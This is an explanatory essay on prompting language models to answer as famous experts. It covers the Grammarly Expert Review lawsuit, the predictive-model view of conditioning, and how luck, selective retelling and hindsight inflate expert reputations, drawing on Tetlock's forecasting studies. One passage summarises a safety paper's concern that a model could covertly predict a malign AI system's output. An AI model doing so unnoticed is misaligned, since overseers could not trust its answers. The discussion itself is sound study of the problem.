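# Asking a language model to answer as a famous expert: reputation, accuracy and overconfidence

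## What it means to ask a text predictor for a famous expert's answer

People often ask a language model to answer as a famous person, such as a scientist explaining a result, an investor judging a company, or a forecaster putting odds on an election. They include the person's name in the prompt (the text the model responds to) and hope the answer will reflect some of the person's judgment as well as their style. Some companies have sold ready-made versions.

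One of them is Grammarly, which makes writing software. In August 2025 it launched Expert Review, a tool that gave paying subscribers comments on their drafts under the names of well-known writers and scholars. These included the novelist Stephen King and the astronomer Carl Sagan, who, as Hiltzik pointed out in *Why an AI firm known for fighting plagiarism has real authors in a fury* (2026), died nearly thirty years ago. Grammarly had apparently asked none of them. Julia Angwin, an investigative journalist who found her own name in the product, describes in her *Class Action Complaint* (2026) how it worked. A subscriber first saw a notice that Grammarly was "finding experts to review your piece", then the line "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin", then short comments in her name, such as "Sharpen the opening", beside particular passages. Clicking on a comment opened a longer suggestion, described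 as "inspired" by Angwin, and a button that inserted a sample rewrite.

The advice did not impress the people who tried it. The technology writer Casey Newton submitted one of his own articles and got generic remarks under the name of the journalist Kara Swisher, according to Digital Watch's *Writer files lawsuit against Grammarly over AI feature using experts' identities*. In a New York Times essay quoted in Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*, Angwin called a sentence written in her name clunky and its point "weirdly unspecific". Both critics were annoyed, one of them was a litigant, and neither ran anything like a test.

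On 11 March 2026 Shishir Mehrotra, the chief executive of Grammarly's parent company Superhuman, apologised and announced that the company was disabling the feature. Angwin sued the same day in federal court in New York, on behalf of everyone in the United States whose name the tool had used without consent (at least hundreds of people, by her estimate). In Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities* (2026), Mehrotra says that the company withdrew the feature before the suit was filed and that the legal claims are without merit. The case is before Judge John G. Koeltl. In early June the legal news service Law360's page on the case, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), listed nothing after the March filing, and there appears to have been no ruling or settlement.

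The suit rests on New York and California laws against using a person's name commercially without permission, so a court could decide it without considering whether the advice was good. But Angwin's complaint also goes beyond the use of her name. She argues that Grammarly was inferring from her published work what she would tell a stranger about a draft. It could infer wrongly, and she might reject the result.

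The philosopher John Kaag recorded thirty hours of commentary on Thoreau's *Walden* for a company called Rebind, whose chatbot passes his remarks on word for word. Grammarly, by contrast, attached scholars' names to feedback that a language model produced. Kaag told Times Higher Education that the names were there to make the feedback feel more credible. A name can certainly have that effect on a reader. Whether it also improves the text is easier to test with forecasts and exam questions, which can be checked against correct answers, than with writing advice, which can't.

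### Text predictors, conditioning and personas

A text predictor is a model trained to continue text. It takes a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). During training, software runs the model on a huge amount of existing writing and adjusts its internal numbers so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. To generate text, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats. A chatbot is a text predictor given further training, much of it on conversations and people's ratings of replies, so that it answers a question instead of, say, continuing with more questions.

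This basic training rewards the model for predicting what people wrote, whether or not it is true. After the words "The capital of Australia is", a good predictor puts most of the probability on Canberra, since most writers get this right, and a little on Sydney, since some do not. If an earlier sentence introduces a list of mistakes from geography tests, Sydney becomes the better prediction, although nothing inside the model has changed. Conditioning means choosing the text before the answer so that the model predicts what would follow such a text.

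*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a large language model as a predictor of the world as seen through a camera. The "camera" is the process by which events leave traces on the internet and software then collects and filters those traces. Prompting the model means supposing that a certain piece of text exists. The model in effect infers the circumstances most likely to have produced that text, then uses them to predict what comes next.

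What a model infers from a prompt depends on its training text. The paper's example is a prompt in which its first author, Evan Hubinger, moves away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to go home to his family. A model whose training text showed that he grew up in the Bay Area would need another explanation, perhaps an earthquake.

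A prompt can supply only observations, which matters a great deal for famous names. Writing "New York Times" above an article does not make it a Times article, and even a web address is text that somebody could have faked or mislabelled. Hubinger and colleagues call this an observation conditional, as opposed to conditioning on a fact about the world. Similarly, a prompt that begins "The following forecaster is almost always right" makes the model predict what comes after such a sentence. On real pages, that is often the work of someone about as accurate as other forecasters.

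All of this is a hypothesis about how language models work. Hubinger and colleagues list several alternatives, including that a model is a loose collection of heuristics. They find it plausible that current models fit the predictive picture, but they are unsure whether it is the best framework for models further trained on human feedback. Nearly every chatbot that people ask to play an expert has had such training, so experiments are needed to establish whether these chatbots behave as the predictive picture suggests.

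The persona is the speaker whose words the model produces under a given prompt. Without special instructions, a chatbot's persona is the helpful assistant its maker trained it to produce. If the prompt tells it to answer as Carl Sagan, the persona is a speaker put together from whatever the training text contained by and about Sagan. The name is only part of the prompt, though. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that a capable model could simulate an author in isolation, because what people write depends on where they are and what is going on around them. If they are right, Sagan on a talk show and Sagan refereeing a journal article are different personas, and the second should be more cautious.

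### The proposal to predict capable people

The safety paper *Conditioning Predictive Models* starts from a problem it treats as unsolved, which researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. Nobody has a reliable way to read out what a model internally represents about the world, so a very capable model might contain the solution to a hard problem and still give no trustworthy sign of it. Hubinger and colleagues therefore look for useful work that a pure predictor could do anyway. They propose conditioning the model on observations that imply capable people are working on a hard problem, then reading the result the model predicts those people would produce.

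In one of the paper's sketches, the model receives an observation of a researcher starting a project and must predict an observation of the outcome a year later. To do this well, it has to work out what the researcher would have done and found during that year, which is the useful work. The paper presents this general approach as the safest known way to get work at or slightly above human level from large language models.

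The answer then depends on whom the model predicts. A good prediction matches what the author would write, even when the author is wrong. A model that accurately continues a weak student's exam paper reproduces the student's errors, even where it would have answered correctly under another prompt. Hubinger and colleagues worry about a worse case, in which the model could predict the output of another AI system with bad aims without anyone noticing. They compare this to a person doing their best to mimic a malign superintelligence, and argue that one should not trust such a person even though they are only human. In their view, having the model write out its reasoning before it answers does not solve the problem, because the user still has to know what sort of reasoner the model is predicting at each step.

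The proposal calls for predicting capable humans, and naming a famous expert selects someone whom many texts describe as capable. For the sake of argument, the paper imagines cameras that are as extensive as possible, including one pointing at a researcher's desk. A predictor with that view would have seen the discarded drafts and failed ideas. The training text of an actual model contains much less of this and much more of what other people later wrote about the researcher. How closely an expert's reputation matches their capability therefore has to be checked for each expert.

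### Three hit rates behind one name

An expert's hit rate is the share of their predictions that came true. A prompt with a famous name mixes three different hit rates, and made-up numbers are enough to show how they differ.

Suppose an economist made 200 public predictions over her career and 110 came true. Her hit rate over her complete record, meaning every prediction she made and its outcome, is 55 percent. Later articles and books repeat 40 of these predictions, 34 of which came true, so a reader who knows her only from such texts would put her hit rate at 85 percent. That is the rate her reputation suggests, where reputation means the part of the complete record that later texts repeat, together with their judgments of it. Now suppose somebody asks a chatbot to answer 200 new questions as this economist, and 120 of its answers turn out to be correct. The hit rate of the model's answers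 under her name is 60 percent.

The third figure can differ from both of the others. It would be higher if the training text contains facts that the economist never came across, and lower if the persona applies her favourite theory to questions where the theory fails. Even a perfect copy of the economist, with her information and her habits, would be right only about 55 percent of the time on questions like hers, so a user who expected 85 percent would trust it too much. Angwin objected that Grammarly's advice might not be what she would say, which is a separate question from whether the advice is correct.

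Hit rates also depend on the questions. The economist chose what to predict, while somebody else chose the chatbot's 200 questions, and comparing 60 percent with 55 means very little unless both answered the same ones. The comparison also lacks a baseline. If the same chatbot gets 60 percent with no name in the prompt, then adding the name did not improve accuracy, however much the answers sounded like her.

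### Scoring the stated confidence

Experts, and models imitating them, also say how sure they are. Speakers are well calibrated if the probabilities they state match how often they are right, so that 70 percent of the claims they give a 70 percent probability come true. Checking calibration takes many claims, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives ten unrelated claims 70 percent each will, by luck, see five or fewer come true about 15 percent of the time. Overconfidence, the failure that matters most for famous names, means giving answers higher probabilities than their accuracy supports, such as 85 percent for answers of which 60 percent are correct.

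Calibration alone can flatter a forecaster who has nothing to offer. Someone who says 50 percent to every question, on a list where half the events happen, is perfectly calibrated and of no use to anybody. The Brier score penalises both faults. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. (Some publications add up the gaps for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every score.)

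A persona might give an 80 percent chance that a central bank will cut interest rates at its next meeting. If the bank cuts, the gap between forecast and outcome is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the score is 0.2² = 0.04. If it does not, the gap is 0.8 and the score is 0.64, a heavy penalty for a confident miss because the gap is squared. A forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25 either way.

For answers with hit rate *h*, all given with the same stated probability *p*, the average score works out as

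$$h(1-p)^2 + (1-h)p^2 = h(1-h) + (p-h)^2.$$

The first term on the right depends only on how often the answers are correct. The second is the penalty for miscalibration, which is zero when *p* equals *h*. The economist's persona is right 60 percent of the time. If it states 60 percent confidence each time, it averages 0.24, slightly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50 percent. If it gives the same answers but states the 85 percent that her reputation suggests, it averages about 0.30, which is worse than always saying 50 percent.

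When a model playing an expert writes "I am 90 percent sure", it predicts the 90 as it does the rest of the reply, as something such an expert would plausibly write. If the training text portrays the expert as bold and usually right, the model could therefore state high confidence as part of imitating the expert's style. The probabilities that the model assigns to tokens don't easily solve this problem, because the chance that a given speaker would write "yes" differs from the chance that the event will happen. Further training may change how a chatbot produces its stated probabilities, so the only way to tell whether they are reliable is to compare them with actual outcomes.

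When a chatbot answers as a famous expert, the accuracy of its answers is always the model's own. Is that accuracy close to the expert's, to what the expert's reputation suggests, or to what the chatbot would have scored without the name? And does the confidence of the reply match the accuracy of the answers or the expert's reputation?

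## How a reputation is built from remembered successes

A gap like the one between the made-up economist's record and her reputation can arise without anyone lying. When enough people make predictions, a few get excellent records by luck, and the public hears about those few. Writers then repeat a famous forecaster's correct predictions more often than the wrong ones. Fame often comes from correctly predicting something that almost nobody expected, which people with poor judgment may do more often than people with good judgment.

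### Luck among many forecasters

Suppose 10,000 people each make ten yes/no predictions. Of these people, 200 (2 percent) are skilled and have a 70 percent chance of getting each prediction right. The other 9,800 are guessing, so they have a 50 percent chance. How many people get at least nine right, and how many of those are skilled?

For a guesser, ten predictions can turn out in 1,024 equally likely ways. One of these has all ten right and ten have exactly nine right, so the chance is 11 in 1,024, or about 1.07 percent. Among 9,800 guessers, that makes about 105 people. For a skilled forecaster, the chance is

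$$10 \times 0.7^9 \times 0.3 + 0.7^{10} \approx 0.121 + 0.028 = 0.149,$$

which gives about 30 of the 200. So about 135 people finish with nine or ten right, and only 22 percent of them are skilled. Their expected hit rate on new questions is

$$0.22 \times 0.7 + 0.78 \times 0.5 \approx 0.54.$$

This group was right 91 percent of the time on the first ten questions and should expect 54 percent on the next ten. Getting nine out of ten right is evidence of skill, since a skilled forecaster is about 14 times as likely as a guesser to do it. But there were 49 guessers for every skilled forecaster to begin with, so most people with that score are still guessers. Even among the roughly 15 people who get all ten right, fewer than six are skilled.

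The result depends heavily on the share of people who are skilled. I made up the 2 percent for this example, and nobody knows the figure for any real profession. If 20 percent were skilled, more than three quarters of the people with nine or ten right would be skilled, and the expected hit rate of those with nine or ten right would be about 66 percent. Longer records raise the skilled share about as much. If everyone in the original group makes twenty predictions, about nine people get at least eighteen right, and seven of them are skilled.

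Paul, an octopus in a German aquarium, correctly predicted eight football matches in a row during the 2010 World Cup. Gardner, in *What we can learn from Paul the Octopus*, puts the odds of that at one in 256 and points out that millions of people, including thousands of pundits, were also predicting the tournament. Some of them were bound to end up with perfect records, and a human with Paul's record would have got book deals. Gardner also discusses Bill Miller, a fund manager who beat the S&P 500 share index fifteen years in a row. Miller's record is harder to dismiss as luck, because a manager with an even chance each year would match it once in 32,768 tries. Whether luck is a good explanation depends on how many funds and possible starting years one counts.

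Lucky people may not know they were lucky. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes research in which participants predicted random events. Those who did well tended to credit skill and expected to do well again. They also believed they could share information that would help others repeat their success. Some of the people with those 105 lucky records would presumably believe what they told interviewers about their method.

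### Hits that writers repeat and misses that they drop

Once somebody is famous, other people write about their predictions, and they do not pick them at random. Let *q* be the forecaster's true hit rate, *h* the chance that later texts repeat a given hit, and *m* the chance that they repeat a given miss. Out of all the predictions, a share *qh* consists of hits that get repeated and a share (1 − *q*)*m* consists of misses that get repeated. A reader who sees only the repeated ones therefore finds an apparent hit rate of

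$$\frac{qh}{qh + (1-q)m}.$$

With *q* = 0.55, *h* = 0.8 and *m* = 0.2, this is 0.44 / (0.44 + 0.09), or 83 percent. The 135 stars in the previous example have an expected hit rate of 54 percent, so they would look almost as good.

The amount that writers forget has no effect by itself. If they repeat hits and misses equally often, even a tiny sample gives the right answer on average. What distorts the picture is the ratio *h*/*m*, as one can see by writing the formula in terms of odds:

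$$\text{apparent odds} = \frac{h}{m} \times \text{true odds}.$$

Later texts repeated 34 of the economist's 110 hits (about 31 percent) and 6 of her 90 misses (about 7 percent), so a hit was about 4.6 times as likely to be repeated as a miss. As a result, hits made up 85 percent of the repeated cases, compared with 55 percent of her full record.

Unequal memory also makes forecasters look more alike than they are. When *h*/*m* is four, a pure guesser appears to be right 80 percent of the time, and a forecaster with a true hit rate of 70 percent appears to be right 90 percent of the time. A reader would need the complete record to calculate the true hit rate from the apparent one, because *h*/*m* is unknown and can't be inferred from the predictions people repeat.

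The same filter affects beliefs about why people succeed. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (2021) divides it into two steps, looking only at the successes and then picking out a few that share a striking feature. A book about investors who trusted their gut usually leaves out the investors who trusted their gut and lost their money, as well as those who got rich by reading balance sheets.

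Sometimes people remember an expert's failures more than their successes. In the interview *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013), Jerker Denrell, a professor of behavioural science at Warwick Business School, mentions the people who expected Elvis Presley and the Beatles to fail. He thinks those judgments were probably sensible given what anyone knew at the time. But the musicians became famous, so people found the old predictions and have laughed at them since. Hardly anyone remembers who correctly predicted that some other band would fail. An expert best known for such a mistake could have a reputation worse than their record.

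### What hindsight does to the record

Knowing the outcome changes how people remember predictions and judge the evidence behind them. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and most of the research on it goes back to Fischhoff's 1975 paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. The formula doesn't account for this bias, because it assumes that a prediction stays the same and that people either repeat it or don't.

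In the first of three experiments, Baruch Fischhoff gave Israeli students a description of about 150 words of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. The students estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group saw only the description. For each of the other four groups, Fischhoff added a sentence saying that a different one of the outcomes had really happened, so three of these groups read a false ending. Among English-speaking students, those who read no ending put the probability of a British victory at 34 percent on average, and those who read that the British had won put it at 57 percent. In all 24 such comparisons across versions and events, students who had read that an outcome happened rated it as more likely than those who had read no ending. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points.

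The ending students read also affected how they judged the evidence. They rated the relevance of each fact in the description on a seven-point scale. One fact was that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Among Hebrew-speaking students, those who read of a British victory rated this fact 5.8, those who read of a Gurka victory rated it 4.1, and those given no ending rated it 4.3.

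Fischhoff accepts that learning an outcome ought to change people's estimates, since it is information, so his other two experiments asked for estimates that the outcome shouldn't affect. In the second, 80 students read an ending and tried to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher, on average, than those of students who didn't know it. In the third, which had 94 participants, those who read an ending had to guess how other students had answered without one, and their guesses for the reported outcome were 8.7 points too high. The third experiment is the closest to what a biographer does, because a biographer also knows how the story ended and will tend to overestimate how clearly the people in it saw the ending coming.

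People also misremember their own predictions. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked students to put probabilities on fifteen possible outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 trip to China, such as a meeting with Mao, or of his trip to the Soviet Union later that year. Between two weeks and several months after the trip, the researchers unexpectedly asked the same students to recall their answers. For events they believed had happened, about three quarters of the students mostly remembered higher probabilities than they had given. The proportion was 67 percent after two weeks and 84 percent after three to six months. For events they believed had not happened, only 57 percent mostly remembered lower probabilities than they had given, which could easily be chance.

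The shifts were large. Fischhoff and Beyth fitted a line to the typical answers. On that line, a student who had given an event a 20 percent chance and later believed it had happened would remember giving it about 61 percent. However, only 23 to 41 students in each group answered the second time, and many of the original participants had dropped out.

Replications of Fischhoff's 1975 paper have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in FORRT's public register of replication studies, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a clear effect, with an average shift of 0.6 standard deviations. Pinto (2024) did not find the effect, and neither did Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), who conclude in *Hindsight Bias* that the original has low replicability. Both failed replications also tested for links with depressive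 symptoms, so they may not be fully independent of each other. Other research has found hindsight bias with different tasks. *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) starts from a 2023 study in which people's memories of their own estimates moved towards the truth, even when they had learned only facts about other objects of the same kind. The bias is probably real, but the size that Fischhoff measured in a few classrooms may not hold for other people and tasks.

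Hindsight bias can hurt or help a forecaster's reputation. On its own, it could make a correct prediction less impressive, because the event looks as though it had always been likely. It helps mostly through what people say afterwards. A forecaster who gave a crash a 20 percent chance may honestly remember giving it about 60 and tell interviewers that she saw it coming. The interviewers are inclined to believe that the signs were visible, because they know the crash happened.

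Newspapers show hindsight bias too. *Hindsight* (Fischhoff, 1974) describes Carl Bowles, a murderer serving a life sentence in Oregon who had been a model prisoner. The prison let him out on an overnight pass and he absconded. A local newspaper then declared that his record, "as we read it now", showed that he could not be trusted. Psychologists have also documented hindsight bias in Wikipedia articles, so some of the text that language models learn from contains it.

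### Why poor forecasters make the boldest calls

Luck and selective memory would inflate reputations even if good and bad forecasters were equally daring. Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that they are not equally daring, and that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment.

The argument starts from a formal model in which forecasters see imperfect signals about the future. Because extreme outcomes are rare, even a strong signal of one is often a false alarm. A forecaster who considers all the available information will therefore usually avoid an extreme prediction, while one who overreacts to the signal will make it. As Christina Fang explains in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, this means the people who correctly predict a surprise tend to be those who overreact.

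Suppose 50 of 1,000 new products become big hits. Test customers give enthusiastic early reviews to 30 of the hits and to 95 of the 950 other products, so only 24 percent of the 125 products with enthusiastic reviews succeed. A careful forecaster who has to answer yes or no for each product says "no" every time and is right about 950 of them. A forecaster who treats the reviews as proof predicts 125 hits. She is wrong about 95 of those and misses 20 other hits, so she is right about only 885 products. Yet she is more likely to be profiled in a magazine, because she foresaw 30 big hits while the careful forecaster foresaw none, and correctly predicting that a product will be unremarkable attracts little attention.

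Denrell and Fang tested the idea in two laboratory experiments. According to Denrell's interview, participants who made wild bets that paid off were, on average, the worst predictors, and other people remembered them for their hits. He thinks the experiments suggest that personality drives some of the boldness, since participants in a laboratory have no television audience to entertain. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* presents the experiments only as illustrations consistent with the model.

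The field evidence comes from a Wall Street Journal survey in which professional economists forecast interest rates and inflation. The analyst who correctly predicted the largest number of unusual outcomes, six, had the worst record overall. His forecasts missed by 41.5 percent on average, compared with 17.4 percent for the other experts. Denrell also describes Sung Won Sohn, who came closest to the actual outcome in the last period of the data by predicting high inflation when most of his colleagues expected it to stay low. Sohn credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans, from which he concluded that people must have money to spend. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the previous two periods.

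### How much can three years of forecasts show?

Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* describes the field data as three years of quarterly forecasts. A post on the investors' blog Daily Speculations dates them from mid-2002 to mid-2005. Its complaint that Denrell and Fang used such a short period, which was already old by the time of the interview, is a good one.

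Studying about 55 forecasters does not make up for covering only three years, because they all faced the same few surprises. If inflation and interest rates had moved differently, different people would have made the lucky calls, and some habitual contrarians might have had good overall records. Somebody who always predicts a recession will look terrible over most three-year periods and excellent over a few. The data can show that bold forecasters did badly in those years, but not how often this happens.

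Daily Speculations also objects that a correlation of 0.53 between forecasters' average errors and a measure of how often they strayed more than 20 percent from the average prediction is close to automatic. The objection has merit. Averaging many forecasts cancels some of their individual errors, so the average usually beats most of the forecasters, and those who stray far from it usually have larger errors. The correlation is useful for anyone deciding whom to believe, but it is a weaker finding than the claim that *correct* extreme predictions are a bad sign. The most striking figure for that claim comes from a single analyst with six hits. The 20 percent threshold can also pick up small disagreements. When short-term interest rates are near 1 percent, as they were in the United States in 2003, it amounts to a fifth of a percentage point.

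Larger datasets support the model's starting point. The economists Bordalo and Gennaioli studied surveys of professional forecasters and found that individuals typically overreact to their own news, although the average forecast underreacts. Halperin and Mazlish used average forecasts from 89 countries, some going back to 1989, and found that unusually high forecasts tend to be too high and unusually low ones too low. Because these are averages, they can't show whether the boldest individuals have the worst records. The tendency to overreact seems well established, but the finding that stars are worse than their colleagues still depends largely on one survey over three years. Denrell goes beyond this evidence when he says that successful bold predictions do not signal competence at all.

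It is also somewhat unclear why the economists in the survey were bold. Denrell says that he and Fang chose interest rates and inflation because the forecasters had no incentive to be optimistic about them. Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, examined the same newspaper's panel because of work suggesting that professional forecasters may gain from being more extreme than accuracy alone would justify. Houck, in *Evaluating the Rationality of the Forecasts of The Wall Street Journal's Panel*, cites a 2002 finding by the economist Owen Lamont that forecasters often move further from the consensus as they become older and more established. If Lamont is right, forecasters can also become bolder after they become famous, and their later predictions may be less reliable than the ones that made them famous.

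### When a striking success is evidence of skill

A success is still some evidence of skill. In *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders*, Denrell, Liu and Maslach (2022) show that the strength of this evidence depends on the chance that a skilled person succeeds divided by the chance that an unskilled person does. In their example there are 100 people of each kind, and 50 percent of the skilled succeed but only 5 percent of the unskilled. That makes 50 skilled successes and 5 unskilled ones, so a person who succeeds has a 91 percent chance of being skilled. If the chances of success were 95 and 50 percent, the gap would still be 45 points, but a successful person would have only a 66 percent chance of being skilled. And if only 2 percent of people were skilled, as among the 10,000 forecasters, a successful person would have only a 17 percent chance of being skilled, even with the original success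 rates of 50 and 5 percent.

The ratio is high where unskilled people hardly ever succeed. Denrell's example is the Olympic 100 metres, which no lucky outsider wins. Luck plays a much larger part in trading shares and founding companies, so a single success there is weaker evidence of skill. For forecasts, much depends on the quality of the available signals. Suppose the enthusiastic reviews had come before 30 of the 50 hits but only 10 of the other 950 products. Then 75 percent of products with such reviews would succeed, and the careful forecaster would predict those hits too. A bold prediction is consistent with good judgment if the evidence at the time justified it, and one has to assess that evidence without hindsight.

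Denrell readily credits the statistician Nate Silver, who called all fifty states correctly in the 2012 US presidential election. In Denrell's view, Silver was saying much the same as many others, but more precisely.

Early success can make later success less informative, because it brings money, contacts and attention. Denrell, Liu and Maslach show this with a model in which half of all people are highly skilled. At first, 60 percent of the skilled and 40 percent of the unskilled succeed. The resources gained from success raise the two groups' chances next time to 70 and 59.5 percent. After a failure, in one version of the model, the skilled still succeed half the time and the unskilled only about 5 percent of the time. A person who succeeds twice then has a 64 percent chance of being skilled, compared with 87 percent for a person who fails and then succeeds. In data on Canadian ice hockey,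 players who reached the top professional league without having been picked for the junior league scored more and earned more than those who had been picked. Investing may be closer to forecasting than hockey is, and a famous investor's later successes could owe a good deal to her first, because she gets offered deals that other investors never see.

In any field, the safest evidence of skill is a long record of predictions that includes the dull ones and the misses. Superforecasters got their title in a tournament that counted every forecast, so selective retelling can't explain their scores. Luck can still explain part of them, because the top scorers among thousands of people will include some who were lucky.

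## What complete records of renowned experts show

Few famous forecasters have let anyone count all of their predictions. In *How to see the future and know it when you see it*, Tetlock and Gardner point out that a well-known pundit has little to gain from entering a tournament against ordinary people, because everybody expects the pundit to win and their research suggests that the pundit may well lose. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist now at the University of Pennsylvania, still collected complete records from 284 experts by asking them the questions himself. He promised anonymity for at least part of the study, so the results describe groups of experts and don't give scores for individual pundits.

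### How 284 experts did

Tetlock began his study in 1984 and published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Tschoegl and Armstrong's *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (2007), the participants were people whose professions included "commenting or offering advice on political and economic trends". They made forecasts inside and outside their own fields.

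A typical question had three possible answers. In the example from jasoncollins.blog's *Expert Political judgment*, economic growth could be below 1.75 percent, between 1.75 and 3.25 percent, or above 3.25 percent. The expert rated each answer from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10, so a 7 meant a probability of 70 percent. Tetlock then scored the experts on calibration and on discrimination, which measures how well they gave high probabilities to things that happened and low ones to things that did not.

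Accounts of the study differ on how many predictions it covered. Tschoegl and Armstrong give 82,361 forecasts, and Zarowin (2006), in *Beware Expert Predictions*, gives the same number of questions. Edesess (2011), in *No More Stupid Forecasts!*, gives 27,450 predictions, and other writers say roughly 28,000. The two figures probably count the same answers in different ways. An answer to a question with three outcomes contains three probabilities, and three times 27,450 is 82,350, which is 11 short of the larger figure. The smaller figure is also about 97 per expert, which fits the "nearly a hundred predictions each" in a book on common sense quoted in *How accurate are the experts on TV?* (2012).

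The experts barely beat someone who gives each of the three outcomes the same probability, a strategy Tetlock compared to a chimpanzee throwing darts. They did better than Berkeley undergraduates but, according to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, *Expert Political Judgment*, about as well as professionals forecasting outside their specialism and much worse than good statistical models. They also overestimated how much would change, specialists more than the others.

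The experts were also overconfident. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when they were 90 percent sure of something, it happened about 70 percent of the time. On yes/no questions, answers with that confidence and hit rate have an average Brier score of 0.25, the same as always saying 50 percent. With a stated confidence of 70 percent, the same answers would have a better (lower) score of 0.21.

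Some groups did far worse. In *The problem with punditry*, Tetlock describes "boomsters", who gave rosy ten-year scenarios an average chance of 65 percent, though only 15 percent came true. "Doomsters" gave bleak scenarios an average of 70 percent, and 12 percent came true. If each scenario counts as one yes/no question, these averages correspond to Brier scores of at least 0.38 and 0.44.

### Fame, overconfidence and styles of thinking

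Tetlock found that the experts most in demand were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues, as Menand reports in *Everybody's an Expert*. Tetlock explains this partly with a distinction from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" interpret events through one big theory, while "foxes" combine many ideas and tend to see the case for the other side. Foxes made better forecasts, but Tetlock writes that hedgehogs get more hits on Google. He thinks a television producer will usually prefer an expert who confidently predicts a coup in Saudi Arabia to one who expects things to stay much the same.

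The links are moderate. In the book, Tetlock reports that experts who tended to argue on both sides of a question were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less prominent (0.28). The second correlation means the habit accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in prominence, so there must have been plenty of well-known foxes. Tetlock also thinks cause and effect run both ways, since overconfident people may be more quotable and may seek more attention. And Google hits are a crude measure of fame, because people can get them for well-known mistakes.

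Tetlock's figures on how experts changed their minds may explain why some stay overconfident for decades. He used the odds they had given in advance to calculate how far each should revise their beliefs once the outcome was known. After a wrong forecast, foxes made 59 percent of the revision they should have made, and hedgehogs made 19 percent. After a correct forecast, foxes made 60 percent and hedgehogs made 80 percent. A hedgehog who is right half the time can therefore grow steadily surer of her theory, because she revises her beliefs much more after a success than after a failure. Hedgehogs also showed more hindsight bias about their own forecasts, and they more often explained a wrong forecast by saying that the predicted event had nearly happened or would happen later.

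Tschoegl and Armstrong defend hedgehogs as a source of advice. Tschoegl forecast the Japanese economy for a bank for six years, and his clients consulted several forecasters to learn the range of plausible outcomes as well as the most likely one. In Tetlock's data, the average hedgehog forecast was close to the average fox forecast because optimists and pessimists cancelled each other out. This is a good reason to consult several hedgehogs, but it does not help anyone who asks only one famous person.

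### Did Tetlock ask the wrong questions?

The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Tackling Tetlock* (Bet On It), accepts that experts are overconfident on controversial questions but objects to drawing wider conclusions. Tetlock screened out questions that experts would find too easy, or "dumb", as his appendix puts it. That removed the questions on which a field has reached a solid consensus, where Caplan would expect experts to beat the public.

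Suppose economists get 95 percent of consensus questions right and 55 percent of disputed ones. They would score 75 percent on a test with equal numbers of each, but 55 percent on a test that leaves out the consensus questions. Both scores would be correct, and which one is relevant depends on the kinds of questions economists are asked.

Contributors to a 2010 symposium on the book in *Critical Review* took up the objection, arguing that experts share a fairly reliable core of knowledge, which politicians ignore when they pick out the most extreme opinions. Bueno de Mesquita (2010) made the separate point that expertise consists of knowing facts about a subject and does not include a reliable way to turn them into predictions. In *Putting political experts to the test*, Buturovic (2010) countered that guessing economic growth within a broad range is much simpler than predicting what a policy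 will do. If experts fail at the easier task, she saw little reason to trust them with the harder one.

In *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011), one of Tetlock's replies to his critics, he and Dan Gardner wrote that the book or the symposium had already dealt with every defence of hedgehogs that the economist John Cochrane raised. The book does include many such checks. Tetlock gave extra credit for bold hits, adjusted for difficulty and gave partial credit for near misses, and only implausibly large adjustments closed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes. But these checks compare two kinds of expert on the same questions, so they don't answer Caplan's complaint about which questions Tetlock asked.

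Tetlock has since conceded much of this point. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues say that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done, and that the book never showed that experts were no better than chimpanzees. They also defend leaving out very easy questions. Anyone could see that Pakistan was more likely than Ireland to build nuclear weapons, so a question about Ireland cannot separate experts from other people. This defense is fair when everybody knows the answer, but less so when experts agree and the public is mistaken.

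The same paper reports forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 and could not finish scoring until 2022. Participants estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, or that particular borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. On nuclear weapons, the specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 and the others 0.057. Giving every country the average rate of change would have scored about 0.08. The two groups were almost equally well calibrated, but the specialists were better at telling the likely countries from the unlikely ones. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and others 0.092, a difference that could be due to chance.

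So expertise helped in one subject but not in another, seemingly similar one. The evidence is limited, since only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the researchers classified them as specialists based on how they described their own work. But it does suggest that a single judgment about experts in all subjects is too crude.

### Ray Kurzweil grades himself

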